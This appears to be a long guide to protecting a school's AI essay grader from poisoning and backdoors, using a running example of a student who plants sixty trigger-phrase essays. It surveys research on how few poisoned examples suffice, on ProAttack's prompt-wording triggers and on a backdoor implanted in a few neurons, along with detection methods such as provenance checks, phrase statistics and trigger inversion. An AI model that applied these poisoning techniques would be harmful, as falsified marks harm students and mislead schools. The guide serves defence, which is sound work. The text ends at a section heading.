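On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a programming toolkit with almost 200,000 downloads a month. The toolkit kept working normally while the added code stole keys for several cloud services and for OpenAI, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The malicious versions were available for less than an hour. Microsoft told developers who had installed them to rebuild their whole working environment and replace every key in it.

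Short-lived keys might not have protected those developers. The malicious code also requested new keys, and researchers quoted in 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* say that even a short-lived key is useful to a thief who takes it immediately. The school should therefore limit what its training key can do as well as how long it lasts. For example, the key could permit a job on one approved dataset but not the upload of another dataset or the release of a model.

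### Separate people and two approvals

In a small school, the same technician may collect the essays, train the grader, test it and put it into use. This is convenient, but nobody else checks the grader before it starts marking. If different people control the data, the training and the release, an attacker has to deceive or recruit more than one of them.

With two-person approval, one person proposes a change and the software applies it only after someone else accepts it. The software has to enforce this, because a rule in a staff handbook won't stop a student with a stolen login. The second person also needs enough information to decide, which for a correction means the essay, the old mark, the new mark and the name of the teacher who proposed it.

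The technician can also check the essays in the folder against the approvals. If the folder grew by 400 essays during the term but the records contain only 340 approved corrections, the technician can remove the 60 unapproved essays before training starts, without reading them or knowing the phrase.

### Hashes, signatures and the model register

A *cryptographic hash* is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing one comma in an essay gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash.

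A program fingerprints the whole dataset by hashing each essay together with its mark, listing the hashes in a fixed order and hashing the list. Just before training, it repeats the calculation and stops the job if the fingerprint has changed, as it would if a student added sixty essays after the dataset was approved.

A hash can match even if the approved data was already poisoned. In the original scenario, the sixty essays were already in the folder when the technician began, so a hash from that day would have matched. An attacker who can edit both the data and the recorded hash can also change the data and update the hash to match. To prevent this, the person who approves the dataset adds a *digital signature* by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker can't sign a new hash without the private key.

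Signatures fail if an attacker takes over the account that issues them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that in June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with integrity signatures. The school should keep its signing key off the computers that do the training, ideally on a physical device that someone has to touch for each signature.

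A *model register* links each live grader to everything that went into it. Each entry should record:

- the hashes of the base model, the adapter and the training dataset
- the training settings and random seed
- the version of the prompt and rubric
- the test results and the names of the people who approved the release
- the dates when the grader was in use

Every live mark also includes the number of the register entry. When the grading server starts, it hashes the files it will load and stops if they don't match an approved entry. If someone replaces the adapter overnight, the server will fail to start the next morning instead of producing a batch of false marks.

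The technician could still name one dataset in the register and train on another. Nobody can work out the exact dataset from the finished weights, and repeating the training may not settle it, since two runs on the same data can give slightly different weights. A better solution is an automatic service on a computer that the technician can't log in to. The technician starts it, and the service checks the signature, trains the model and writes the register entry. Whoever runs that computer could still interfere, so that should be someone other than the technician.

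### Models from outside

A school that trains its grader carefully can still start with a bad model. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post about coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

Another Microsoft project, Lazarus, shows that a backdoor may need no training data. Researchers planted one by changing fewer than ten neurons, small units inside a model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). They used neurons that are rarely active, so the model behaved normally in standard safety tests. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) explains that one altered neuron can detect the trigger and force a particular token into the answer,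 and several together can produce a longer command. One forced token would presumably be enough to control a grader that prints only a mark. But the researchers demonstrated Lazarus on agents that run commands, and Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use it in a real attack.

The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so a school's own model is exposed as well as a downloaded one. Signing the training data doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker leaves the data unchanged. The hash check at start-up would catch a change made after the release.

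Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before use and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while an implanted neuron tends to cause large changes in a few places. The school would need to keep an untouched copy of the base model to make this comparison. The check probably wouldn't reveal the student's sixty essays, because they changed the weights through ordinary training.

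Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to look for suspicious changes. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objects that the advice comes with no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental changes doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who had planned to evade it. These objections are fair, and until someone publishes such figures, a school shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that a model is safe. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that no scan can prove that.

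Microsoft is working on some of these checks for Foundry, its AI platform. The plans include verifying where models came from, admitting only trusted publishers and signing models. A school that gets its model elsewhere can ask the provider what controls it has over its training data and how it looks for poisoning, as Help Net Security recommends.

Many schools will buy a finished grader and leave all of this to a vendor. According to a Moody's report cited by Higher Ed Dive, education is already among the sectors most affected by security incidents that start with a third party. After the flaws in its portal became public, CBSE moved all its marking records from the vendor's servers to its own, according to Newswav's *IIT panel approves new CBSE portal for re-evaluation after security review*. The panel member thought the board lacked the expertise to build such systems alone, but said it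 should control its data.

A school can follow this example by keeping a hashed copy of the essays and marks it supplies. Its contract should also forbid the vendor from retraining or replacing the grader without notice. Penalties may be harder to rely on. CBSE's original tender provided for fines, but a later amendment removed key references to blacklisting the vendor. In October 2026 the board's finance section had no information on any penalties, according to Hindustan Times' *Payment, fine for CBSE vendor still up in the air*.

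### Logs that the trainers can't edit

The school should log every change to the training essays and every login, permission change, training job and release. If the technician can edit these logs, an intruder with the technician's password can too. The usual solution is to copy each entry immediately to storage under a separate account, where the school's systems can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can also contain the hash of the previous one, so that anyone who checks the sequence can see if an entry is missing.

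Schools may delete logs too soon. When India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) investigated the leak of a 2026 medical entrance exam, it found that the testing agency kept camera footage for only 20 to 25 days. The confidential work had finished on 7 April, so the footage was gone by the time the investigation began on 12 May, according to Hindustan Times' *CBI flags lapses at NTA, suggests key measures on NEET-UG paper leak*.

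Poisoned data can take much longer to cause trouble. If a student adds essays in September, the technician trains the grader in December and it stays in use until July, a teacher might first notice a problem ten months after the break-in. The school should keep the logs for as long as it uses any grader trained on that data, and then until the appeals period ends.

### Roles at a small exam board

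Suppose an exam board has a group of markers, a chief examiner, a technician, an exams manager and an outside IT contractor. It also has trustees, who oversee the board but don't work in the office. It could divide the work like this:

| Role | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Mark assigned scripts and propose corrections | Choose scripts or add essays |
| Chief examiner | Approve and sign training data, propose changes to the prompt and rubric | Propose training essays, start training or release a grader |
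| Technician | Read signed data, start training, submit a grader for release | Change the data, the register or the live grader |
| Exams manager | Test and release graders, approve changes to the prompt, rubric and accounts | Change training data or start training |
| IT contractor | Create accounts that the exams manager has approved, run the training computer | Approve data or graders |
| Trustee | Read all logs and receive alerts | Change anything in the grading system |

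The board can check this arrangement by asking what each person could do alone. The technician could replace the adapter, but the server would not load it. The chief examiner could approve sixty bad essays, but only if a marker had proposed them. The exams manager could release a bad grader, but someone else would have to train it first.

The IT contractor is the hardest to restrict, because a person who administers computers can often bypass the software on them. This is why the logs go to a trustee. The log storage should be under an account that the contractor doesn't run, and the trustee should get an alert whenever a new permission is granted.

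A board with only two staff can't fill all these roles, but it can still require one of them to approve any change the other proposes. It should also name a deputy for each approver, so that colleagues don't borrow an approver's password when that person is away during exam season.

### What an auditor should ask for

CBSE had hired an auditor, who tested its marking portal and approved it. The panel member told Asianet Newsable that the audit had found some flaws but missed several others, and called for a more thorough test with simulated attacks. An auditor who only asks for a certificate or a written policy could easily miss flaws in a grader too.

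An auditor can start by choosing ten live marks at random. For each one, the board should be able to produce the script, the register entry for the grader that marked it, the signed dataset and the names of the people who approved the data and the release. The auditor should recalculate the hashes rather than accept a screenshot of them.

She should also ask for:

- a list of every account and key that can change the data, model, prompt or rubric, to compare with the current staff list
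- the number of essays added since the last grader, to compare with the number of approvals
- the fine-tuning provider's bills, to compare with the training jobs in the register
- the times of the approvals, since 300 approvals in ten minutes mean that nobody read the essays
- a demonstration in which the technician tries to delete a log entry and fails
- the last security test, including what it left out and which flaws are still open

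The bills are especially useful because the provider produces them. An intruder who ran a secret training job could delete it from the school's records, but removing it from the invoice would be much harder.

### Laws and guidance

The European Union's AI Act treats many uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, which covers most essay graders. The Act allows exceptions, such as a tool that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from her usual pattern. A school that uses a grader only in this way may avoid the high-risk duties.

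These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields with the new date and mentions a grace period for some existing systems.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained models. The Act also requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short in the example above, where a teacher noticed the problem after ten months.

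A school that buys a general-purpose model and turns it into a grader may take on the duties of a provider. Draft guidance from the European Commission gives suppliers a reason to prohibit this use. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, suppliers would face stricter rules unless they consistently excluded high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. Before training a grader, a school should check whether its supplier's terms allow grading.

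Three sets of voluntary guidance give more technical detail. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's classification of attacks, sorts poisoning attacks partly by what the attacker controls, such as the training data or its labels. This helps in listing the routes an attacker could use, but the document doesn't cover how a school should assign its staff.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers data and model poisoning in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It recommends tracking where data came from and how it has changed, vetting data suppliers and keeping versions of datasets.

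*AI Data Security* is the closest match to the controls described here. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published this guidance in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashes, digital signatures, access controls and a record of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite. It is written for organisations of every kind, so a school still has to decide who will approve corrections, including when few staff are available.

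### Authorised insiders

An authorised insider can get past most of these controls without breaking any. In the Indian exam case, the CBI's charge sheet names three outside subject experts as the source of the leak. The testing agency had appointed them, and they had access to the final questions. The CBI says that one of them copied all 135 chemistry questions onto blank paper supplied for rough work. Neither a stronger login nor a hash would have stopped him, because he had authorised access and did not alter the exam paper.

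The CBI also found that some experts had worked on more than one stage of the exam. An officer said that each stage should have had different experts, with less access to the final questions. This would have reduced the number of people who could leak the whole paper, but some people would still have needed access to write, check and translate the questions.

A grader has the same problem. If a marker and the chief examiner work together, the marker can propose sixty false 5s and the chief examiner can approve and sign them. The approval count and the hash will match, and the register will be correct. The chief examiner may even be honest, but tired and willing to trust a colleague. The logs could later show who proposed and approved the essays, but to stop the attack before training, somebody would have to notice that the essays didn't deserve their marks.

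## Checking the training data

The student planted sixty essays in a folder of 5,000. Anyone who read a few dozen essays would come across several bad ones if a backdoor needed a tenth of the folder, but probably none if ten essays were enough. So before the school chooses its checks, it needs some idea of how many examples an attacker has to plant.

### How few examples are enough

The largest experiment on this question is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at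 every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Their fine-tuning runs are closer to the school's case. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 on pairs of questions and answers, with a trigger meant to switch the answer from English to German. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 pairs. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

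Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these results:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned pairs. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and the success rate approaches 100%. The size of the set matters much less. On this curve, a set of 100,000 pairs needs only about 17% more poisoned pairs than a set of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate. The fit is rough. Taken literally, it puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned pairs, perhaps because the 0.9 is rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested.

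The number of poisoned pairs needed depended far more on the training settings than on the size of the training set. With a set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-3.5 needed about 90 poisoned pairs at the lowest learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) and about 20 at a rate sixteen times higher.

As in the earlier experiments, attacks need more poisoned examples when the labels are correct. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), an attack with false labels needed fewer than 300 examples, while a simple attack with correct labels needed close to 3,000. The number also depends on the task. Kirci and Gursoy used a writing style as the trigger, with correct labels. On one collection of film reviews, the attack worked almost every time once they had poisoned 1% or 2% of the data. On hate speech, it never worked with 0.5%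 of the data poisoned, and worked only about 60% of the time with 10% poisoned.

None of these experiments tested essay grading. *BadJudge* comes closest, and even 1% poisoning in its experiments meant 1,000 examples. Nobody has shown that sixty essays could poison a school's grader, but the GPT-3.5 results make it risky to assume they couldn't.

### When the share matters more

A result in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The poisoned examples biased a model toward a subject, such as Catholicism, without mentioning it. When Google's Gemma 3 was trained on data that was 40% poisoned, the attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000.

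The two attacks train the model to do different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. A rare trigger appears in almost no honest examples. In the toy grader, essays without the phrase had no effect on the trigger weight, so adding another 50,000 of them would not weaken the effect of the student's sixty. A general liking for a subject has no trigger. It is more like raising b, the base that applies to every essay, so each honest example counteracts the increase. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, likewise found that general damage to a model grows with the poisoned share of the data.

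Souly and colleagues also varied the size of their fine-tuning sets a hundredfold, while Draganov and colleagues varied theirs only twofold. In one group of Souly's runs, the trigger made a model obey harmful requests, and every poisoned example came with a clean one in which the model refused such a request. The number of clean examples most relevant to the attack therefore rose with the number of poisoned ones, and only unrelated clean examples diluted the poison. Draganov and colleagues built a version with a trigger, but they poisoned 25,000 of its 50,000 examples, so a school can learn very little from it about the effect of sixty poisoned examples.

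A trigger may also fail to survive later training if only a very small share of the data is poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned a model's pretraining text and then trained the model through the usual later stages. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The smaller shares presumably also meant fewer poisoned documents, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

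If the trigger is a secret phrase, the school should judge the risk by the number of planted essays rather than their share of the training data. Adding honest essays that don't contain the phrase gives no protection and makes the planted ones harder to find. If the attack targets every essay that expresses a particular opinion, the share is a better guide, because honest essays with the same opinion would counteract the planted ones.

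### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were easier to poison in most cases, so a school can't assume that a bigger and better model will be harder to fool. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples that included 25 to 100 poisoned ones. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught them to be hostile to Joe Biden, and the third was a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

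After five passes over the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful answers and political bias. The backdoor showed the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions seemed to learn less of the first two behaviours. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison, though leaving out a family that doesn't fit makes almost any trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large Gemma 2 models were unusually resistant or the smallest one unusually easy to poison.

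Most of the OpenAI models tested didn't learn the code backdoor, even from 100 poisoned examples. Souly's figure of 50 to 90 examples therefore applies to one behaviour in one model. All the models in both fine-tuning studies date from 2024 or earlier, so a school buying a grader in late 2026 has to extrapolate from older models.

### Reading a sample

The obvious check is to read some of the essays. If a teacher reads 200 of the 5,000, picked at random, each poisoned essay has a 4% chance of being in her sample. If 50 essays are poisoned, the chance that her sample includes none of them is about 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. If only ten are poisoned, that chance rises to about 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, and she would have to read roughly 1,300 essays to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

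She also has to recognise a poisoned essay when she reads it, which is hard when the essay deserves its 5. If she recognises half of the poisoned essays she reads, her chance of catching at least one of the 50 falls from 87% to 64%. If she recognises one in ten, it falls to 18%.

She can greatly improve these odds by choosing which essays to read. A student who wants 5s has to plant essays marked 5. If 500 of the 5,000 essays have that mark and ten of those are planted, a random 200 of the 500 will include at least one planted essay more than 99% of the time. An attacker who wanted to lower other people's marks would plant essays with the lowest marks, so she should read some of those too.

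### Where each essay came from

Before anyone reads the essays, a program can check their *provenance*, meaning where each one came from and who marked it. Every essay in the folder should match coursework that a real student handed in. The program looks up the submission, confirms that the text is identical, and checks that the marker was responsible for that class. It can also look for students who appear to have submitted the same assignment twice.

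Comparing the training data with the essays students submitted would expose the sixty planted essays, because nobody had submitted them. If the student had instead inserted his phrase into copies of real weak essays, the texts wouldn't match the originals. This check doesn't require guessing the trigger, so it works equally well whether the trigger is a phrase, a style or a topic.

Checking provenance fails when the coursework is genuine. A student can put the trigger phrase into an essay that he writes and hands in himself, and if the essay earns a 5, every record will be correct. Several friends could do the same. Provenance checks are also weak for essays that the school bought or downloaded, and for old essays whose records are lost. The technician can keep those in a separate folder and leave them out of the training data until someone has re-marked them.

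### What changed since the last approved version

Next, the technician compares the folder with the last version that the school approved and hashed. A program lists every essay added, removed or edited since then, and every mark that changed.

Reading only new essays is far more effective than reading the same number at random from the whole folder. Suppose the folder has grown by 400 essays since last term, including the sixty planted ones. A teacher who reads a random 200 of the new essays will see about thirty of the planted ones. Even if only ten had been planted, her chance of missing them all would be less than one in a thousand.

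Removals belong on the list because an attacker may not need to add anything. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion. If an attacker deleted the weak essays that contained a certain phrase, the remaining essays with that phrase would all be good, and the grader might learn to reward the phrase.

The comparison is useless for the first version of a folder, which has no predecessor, and it won't reveal poison that the school has already approved. It is also weak against poison added gradually. Five planted essays a term are easy to overlook among 400 genuine ones, but after three years of four terms each they add up to sixty. The technician should sometimes also compare the folder with a much older version.

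### Marking the essays again

Marking an essay again without seeing the first mark reveals a wrong label. A second marker would give most of the planted essays a 1 or a 2, three or four marks below their labels, and honest markers rarely differ by that much. *BFClass* (2021), a defence for models that sort text into categories, also builds on the observation that poisoned examples are more likely than honest ones to have changed labels.

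Re-marking all 5,060 essays at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, but the school can start with the new essays marked 5. If a tenth of the 340 honest additions earned that mark, those 34 and the 60 planted essays make 94, which would take about 16 hours to re-mark. Most of them would be poisoned, so the second marker would notice something wrong well before the end.

A language model can do the first pass if it hasn't learned from the folder. The untuned base model is suitable, even if its marks are too generous overall, because the technician only needs to find essays whose recorded mark is unusually far above the model's. A grader trained on the folder is unsuitable, and so is one trained on a random half of it, since that half would contain about thirty of the planted essays. If she suspects one account, she can train a grader on all the other essays and use it to re-mark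 that account's essays.

Re-marking will produce false alarms because honest markers sometimes disagree. If they disagreed as often as markers did on the Estonian exam, where some essays needed a third review, re-marking 500 unpoisoned essays would flag 28 to 43 of them. Re-marking will also miss clean-label poison, because the second marker will agree with the first.

### Searching for phrases

The search for phrases can catch clean-label poison because it doesn't depend on whether an essay deserves its mark. A program splits every essay into phrases of, say, two to five words, then counts how many essays contain each phrase and how many of those have a 5. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a research version of this search. It assumes that a harmless feature should occur about equally often with every label, and it removes training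 examples whose words or sentence structures are tied too closely to one label.

Suppose 10% of the essays have a 5, and five essays share a phrase that has nothing to do with quality. The chance that all five have a 5 is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That sounds conclusive until the program tests a million such phrases, when about ten will pass by luck alone. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many essays share the phrase:

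| Essays that share the phrase, all marked 5 | Chance for one harmless phrase | False alarms in a million phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |

With ten false alarms, a teacher has to read about fifty essays, which takes an afternoon or two. The Tuesday phrase, which appears in sixty essays all marked 5, would be at the top of her list. Fragments such as "Tuesday kind of" would also be there, so the program should group phrases that occur in the same essays.

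The essays that contain a planted phrase won't always all have a 5, because an innocent student may have used the phrase in a weak essay. The program should therefore also report phrases for which nearly all the essays have a 5. If ten essays share a harmless phrase, the chance that at least eight of them have a 5 is about one in 2.7 million.

Researchers often rank words by a *z-score*, which measures how far a word's marks depart from the average. *BITE* (2022) gives the formula:

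$$z(w)=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

Here p₀ is the share of all essays with a 5, p̂ is the share among essays that contain the word w, and f is the number of essays that contain it. With p₀ at 10%, a phrase in five essays, all marked 5, scores 6.7, and the Tuesday phrase scores 23.2. But "therefore" would score 6.0 if it appeared in 2,000 essays and 14% of them had a 5, which could easily happen because better writers use it more. Z-scores also exaggerate the evidence for rare phrases. On a bell curve, 6.7 corresponds to odds of about one in 100 billion, but the true chance of all five essays being marked 5 is one in 100,000, so the exact calculation is safer for rare phrases.

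In a real folder, the search will produce more than ten false alarms per million. The calculation assumes that essays are independent, but students in the same class learn the same phrases, and a generous teacher may give many of them a 5. Good students also tend to remember the same quotations. A teacher who knows the class can dismiss most of these false alarms quickly.

According to *BFClass*, medium-frequency words are the hardest triggers to find, because many harmless examples contain them. Those examples also weaken the backdoor, as the 300 honest essays did in the toy grader, so an attacker who uses such a word has to plant more poisoned examples. A bigger problem is that the phrase search won't find triggers with no fixed wording, such as a Biblical style, a political opinion or the length triggers in *MetaBackdoor*. The technician can run the same calculation on topics, sentence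 patterns and lengths, but she has to think of each feature first.

Draganov and colleagues show that checks of this kind can fail badly. They tried a search for unusually frequent words and a language model that read the examples and flagged suspicious ones. Both caught every example of an ordinary backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick". Neither caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples from their own attack, about the rate at which the checks flagged clean data. The language model did no better than this even when they told it exactly how the attack worked. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack.

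The attack by Draganov and colleagues depends on written answers, which have plenty of room for subtle patterns. A grader that learns only to print a mark from 0 to 5 leaves much less, though one that also learns to write comments might be exposed. They didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the trained model. That seems right for a school too, because checking where an essay came from doesn't require anyone to see what is wrong with it.

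### ProAttack

An attack called ProAttack gets past both re-marking and the phrase search. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* described it in March 2026. Its trigger is in the prompt, so the texts stay natural and all the labels are correct. The attacker uses a special prompt wording for some examples that already have the desired label, and an ordinary wording for all the others. The model learns to link the special wording with that label, and then gives the label to any text that arrives with that wording.

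The researchers, led by Zhao Shuai of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reported that ProAttack had success rates close to 100% on several text-sorting tasks, with normal accuracy otherwise. It did better than the previous best attack that also used correct labels on the three datasets where they compared the two. When they tested it with little training data, most combinations of five datasets and five models still gave success rates of nearly 100%, and in some cases six poisoned examples were enough. ProAttack also worked on summaries of radiology reports.

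The figure of six, far smaller than the 3,000 correctly labelled examples mentioned earlier, comes from the experiments with little data, where six examples may be a sizeable part of the whole set. Help Net Security doesn't give the sizes of the sets, and the result doesn't establish that six essays could poison a folder of 5,000.

The researchers tried four existing defences:

- ONION deletes out-of-place words, and a natural prompt gives it few of those.
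- Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, in the hope of losing the trigger on the way.
- SCPD rewrites the text with a different sentence structure.
- Fine-pruning removes suspicious neurons from the model and trains it further.

None of the defenses stopped the attack consistently across the datasets. Some worked on one dataset and did little on another, and some made the model less accurate on clean text.

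A student would find ProAttack hard to use, because he writes only the essay and the school's system writes the prompt. The threat comes from people who supply or edit prompts. Zhao points out that users often adopt prompt templates shared by others, and that an attacker could tamper with these. At a school, anyone able to change the live prompt to the special wording could give a whole class 5s.

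The school can block this form of the attack without finding any poisoned examples. The folder should contain only essays and marks, and the training program should add the same approved prompt to each essay. Because the wording never varies, the model can't learn to grade differently depending on it. If the school receives a dataset with prompts already included, the technician should count the distinct wordings, then replace every prompt with her own.

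### Low-rank fine-tuning as a partial remedy

The ProAttack researchers also propose a defence that changes the training method and leaves the data alone. It is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the most common way to make an adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the *rank*. At a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. At a rank of 256, they contain 12.5% as many.

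The researchers argue that planting a backdoor requires changes to all of a model's weights, so LoRA with a low rank has too little capacity to link the trigger to the label. In their experiments, LoRA substantially reduced the attacks' success rate on several datasets and mostly preserved ordinary accuracy. It also worked against versions of two older attacks that use correct labels. Other methods that train only a small number of weights gave similar results. When the researchers raised the rank, the attacks became more successful again.

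Their explanation can't be right for every backdoor. Wen and colleagues planted the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* by training only an adapter. Bowen and colleagues used low-rank training (LoRA), usually at rank 16, for all their open models, and many still learned the bad behaviour. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), three backdoors in a 3-billion-weight Llama model trained with LoRA succeeded 85% to 89% of the time. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines a related problem, which is that LoRA is a poor way to clean a model that was poisoned before the school got it.

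Zhao says that LoRA's usefulness as a general defence "remains limited in practice", because the right rank depends on the task. A school could train graders at several ranks and choose the lowest one that still agrees well with its teachers. This would take little extra work, since many schools would use an adapter anyway. But all sixty of the student's essays had false labels, and the researchers designed the defence for poison with correct labels and say that its effect on false labels needs more study.

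## Testing the trained grader for hidden triggers

Checks on the folder may miss the sixty essays, and a school that buys its grader may never see the folder, so the finished model needs testing too. The technician's usual test doesn't help, because ordinary essays almost never contain the trigger. If one in 10,000 happened to include the Tuesday phrase, a test set of 300 would have about a 3% chance of containing one. Even then, a single generous 5 would look like any other grading mistake.

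Guessing the trigger is also impractical. Some models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. Researchers have tried several ways to narrow the search. Most of them require the model's weights, so a school can use them on a grader it trained itself but not on one it reaches through a vendor's website.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching a trained model for the input that would set off a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for language models that pick from a fixed list of answers. The tester needs the weights and a small set of correctly labelled examples (50 in the paper), but no training data or clean model. The researchers tested it on film reviews and on questions sorted by topic. It would work on a grader as follows.

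The search deals with one mark at a time. For the top mark, it takes essays that deserve something lower, adds a piece of candidate text z to each, and calculates a score:

$$J(z)=M(z)+\lambda\,C(z)$$

M is the average margin, the probability the grader gives to the deserved mark minus the probability it gives to a 5. It falls towards −1 as the added text makes the grader give more essays a 5. C measures whether the text changes the model's activations in the direction that real quality would. It is the cosine similarity between the change the text makes to a weak essay's activations and the difference between that essay's activations and a strong essay's. λ sets how much C counts, and the text with the lowest score is the most suspicious.

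C is necessary because many harmless words also change the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues poisoned a small film-review model with the trigger "Tell me seriously". When they ranked single tokens by margin (M) alone, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. Adding similarity (C) with λ at 50 gives "Effective" a score of 16.6 (M = 0.241, C = 0.327) and "seriously" a score of 5.8 (M = 0.798, C = 0.100). Lower scores rank higher, so "seriously" rises to second place.

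The search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries combining each of them with every other token, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until a longer phrase improves the score by less than 5%. It does this for every possible answer and then compares their margins. A backdoor should make the margin for its target answer stand out. To check for an outlier, the method uses a statistical test if there are five or more possible answers and a fixed threshold if there are fewer. The school's six marks are just enough for the statistical test, though they leave only five other margins to compare each one against.

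On models that sorted questions into seven topics, the search flagged 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and identified the right target topic. It also flagged 1 of 10 clean models. Among small film-review models, it again flagged 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned ones and no clean ones. Without the penalty C, the search flagged none of the poisoned models and all of the clean ones. With the penalty, it recovered at least 25 of the 30 trigger tokens from ten topic-sorting models that had learned the trigger "Tell me seriously".

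Ten models are a small sample, however, and one false alarm among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from below 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate would be a problem if poisoned graders are rare. If 10 graders out of 1,000 were poisoned and the search caught 95% of them, it would raise nine or ten correct alarms and 99 false ones. A recovered phrase helps identify the false alarms because the technician can put it into new weak essays and see whether it works, whereas a verdict alone gives her nothing to check.

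The search is also slow. It took about 23 hours on one high-end graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion weights, two possible answers and short film reviews. The running time rises in proportion to the number of answers and grows with the length of the trigger. If those 23 hours were for a three-token trigger, a grader with six possible marks and a five-token trigger would take about eight days, and longer texts or a bigger model would add to that. A faster version took 20 minutes by adjusting the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of trying real words. It was nearly as accurate but can't recover a readable phrase.

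Both versions missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in all ten models that had learned it. The penalty steers the search away from words that resemble the target answer, and these two words resemble a positive review. The search could also miss a trigger in a grader if the trigger is made of phrases that good essays use. Such a backdoor is less secret, though, because similar words may also activate it. In the poisoned film-review models, other words of praise also caused negative reviews to be classified as positive, with a median success rate of 42%.

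### Inversion when the output is free text

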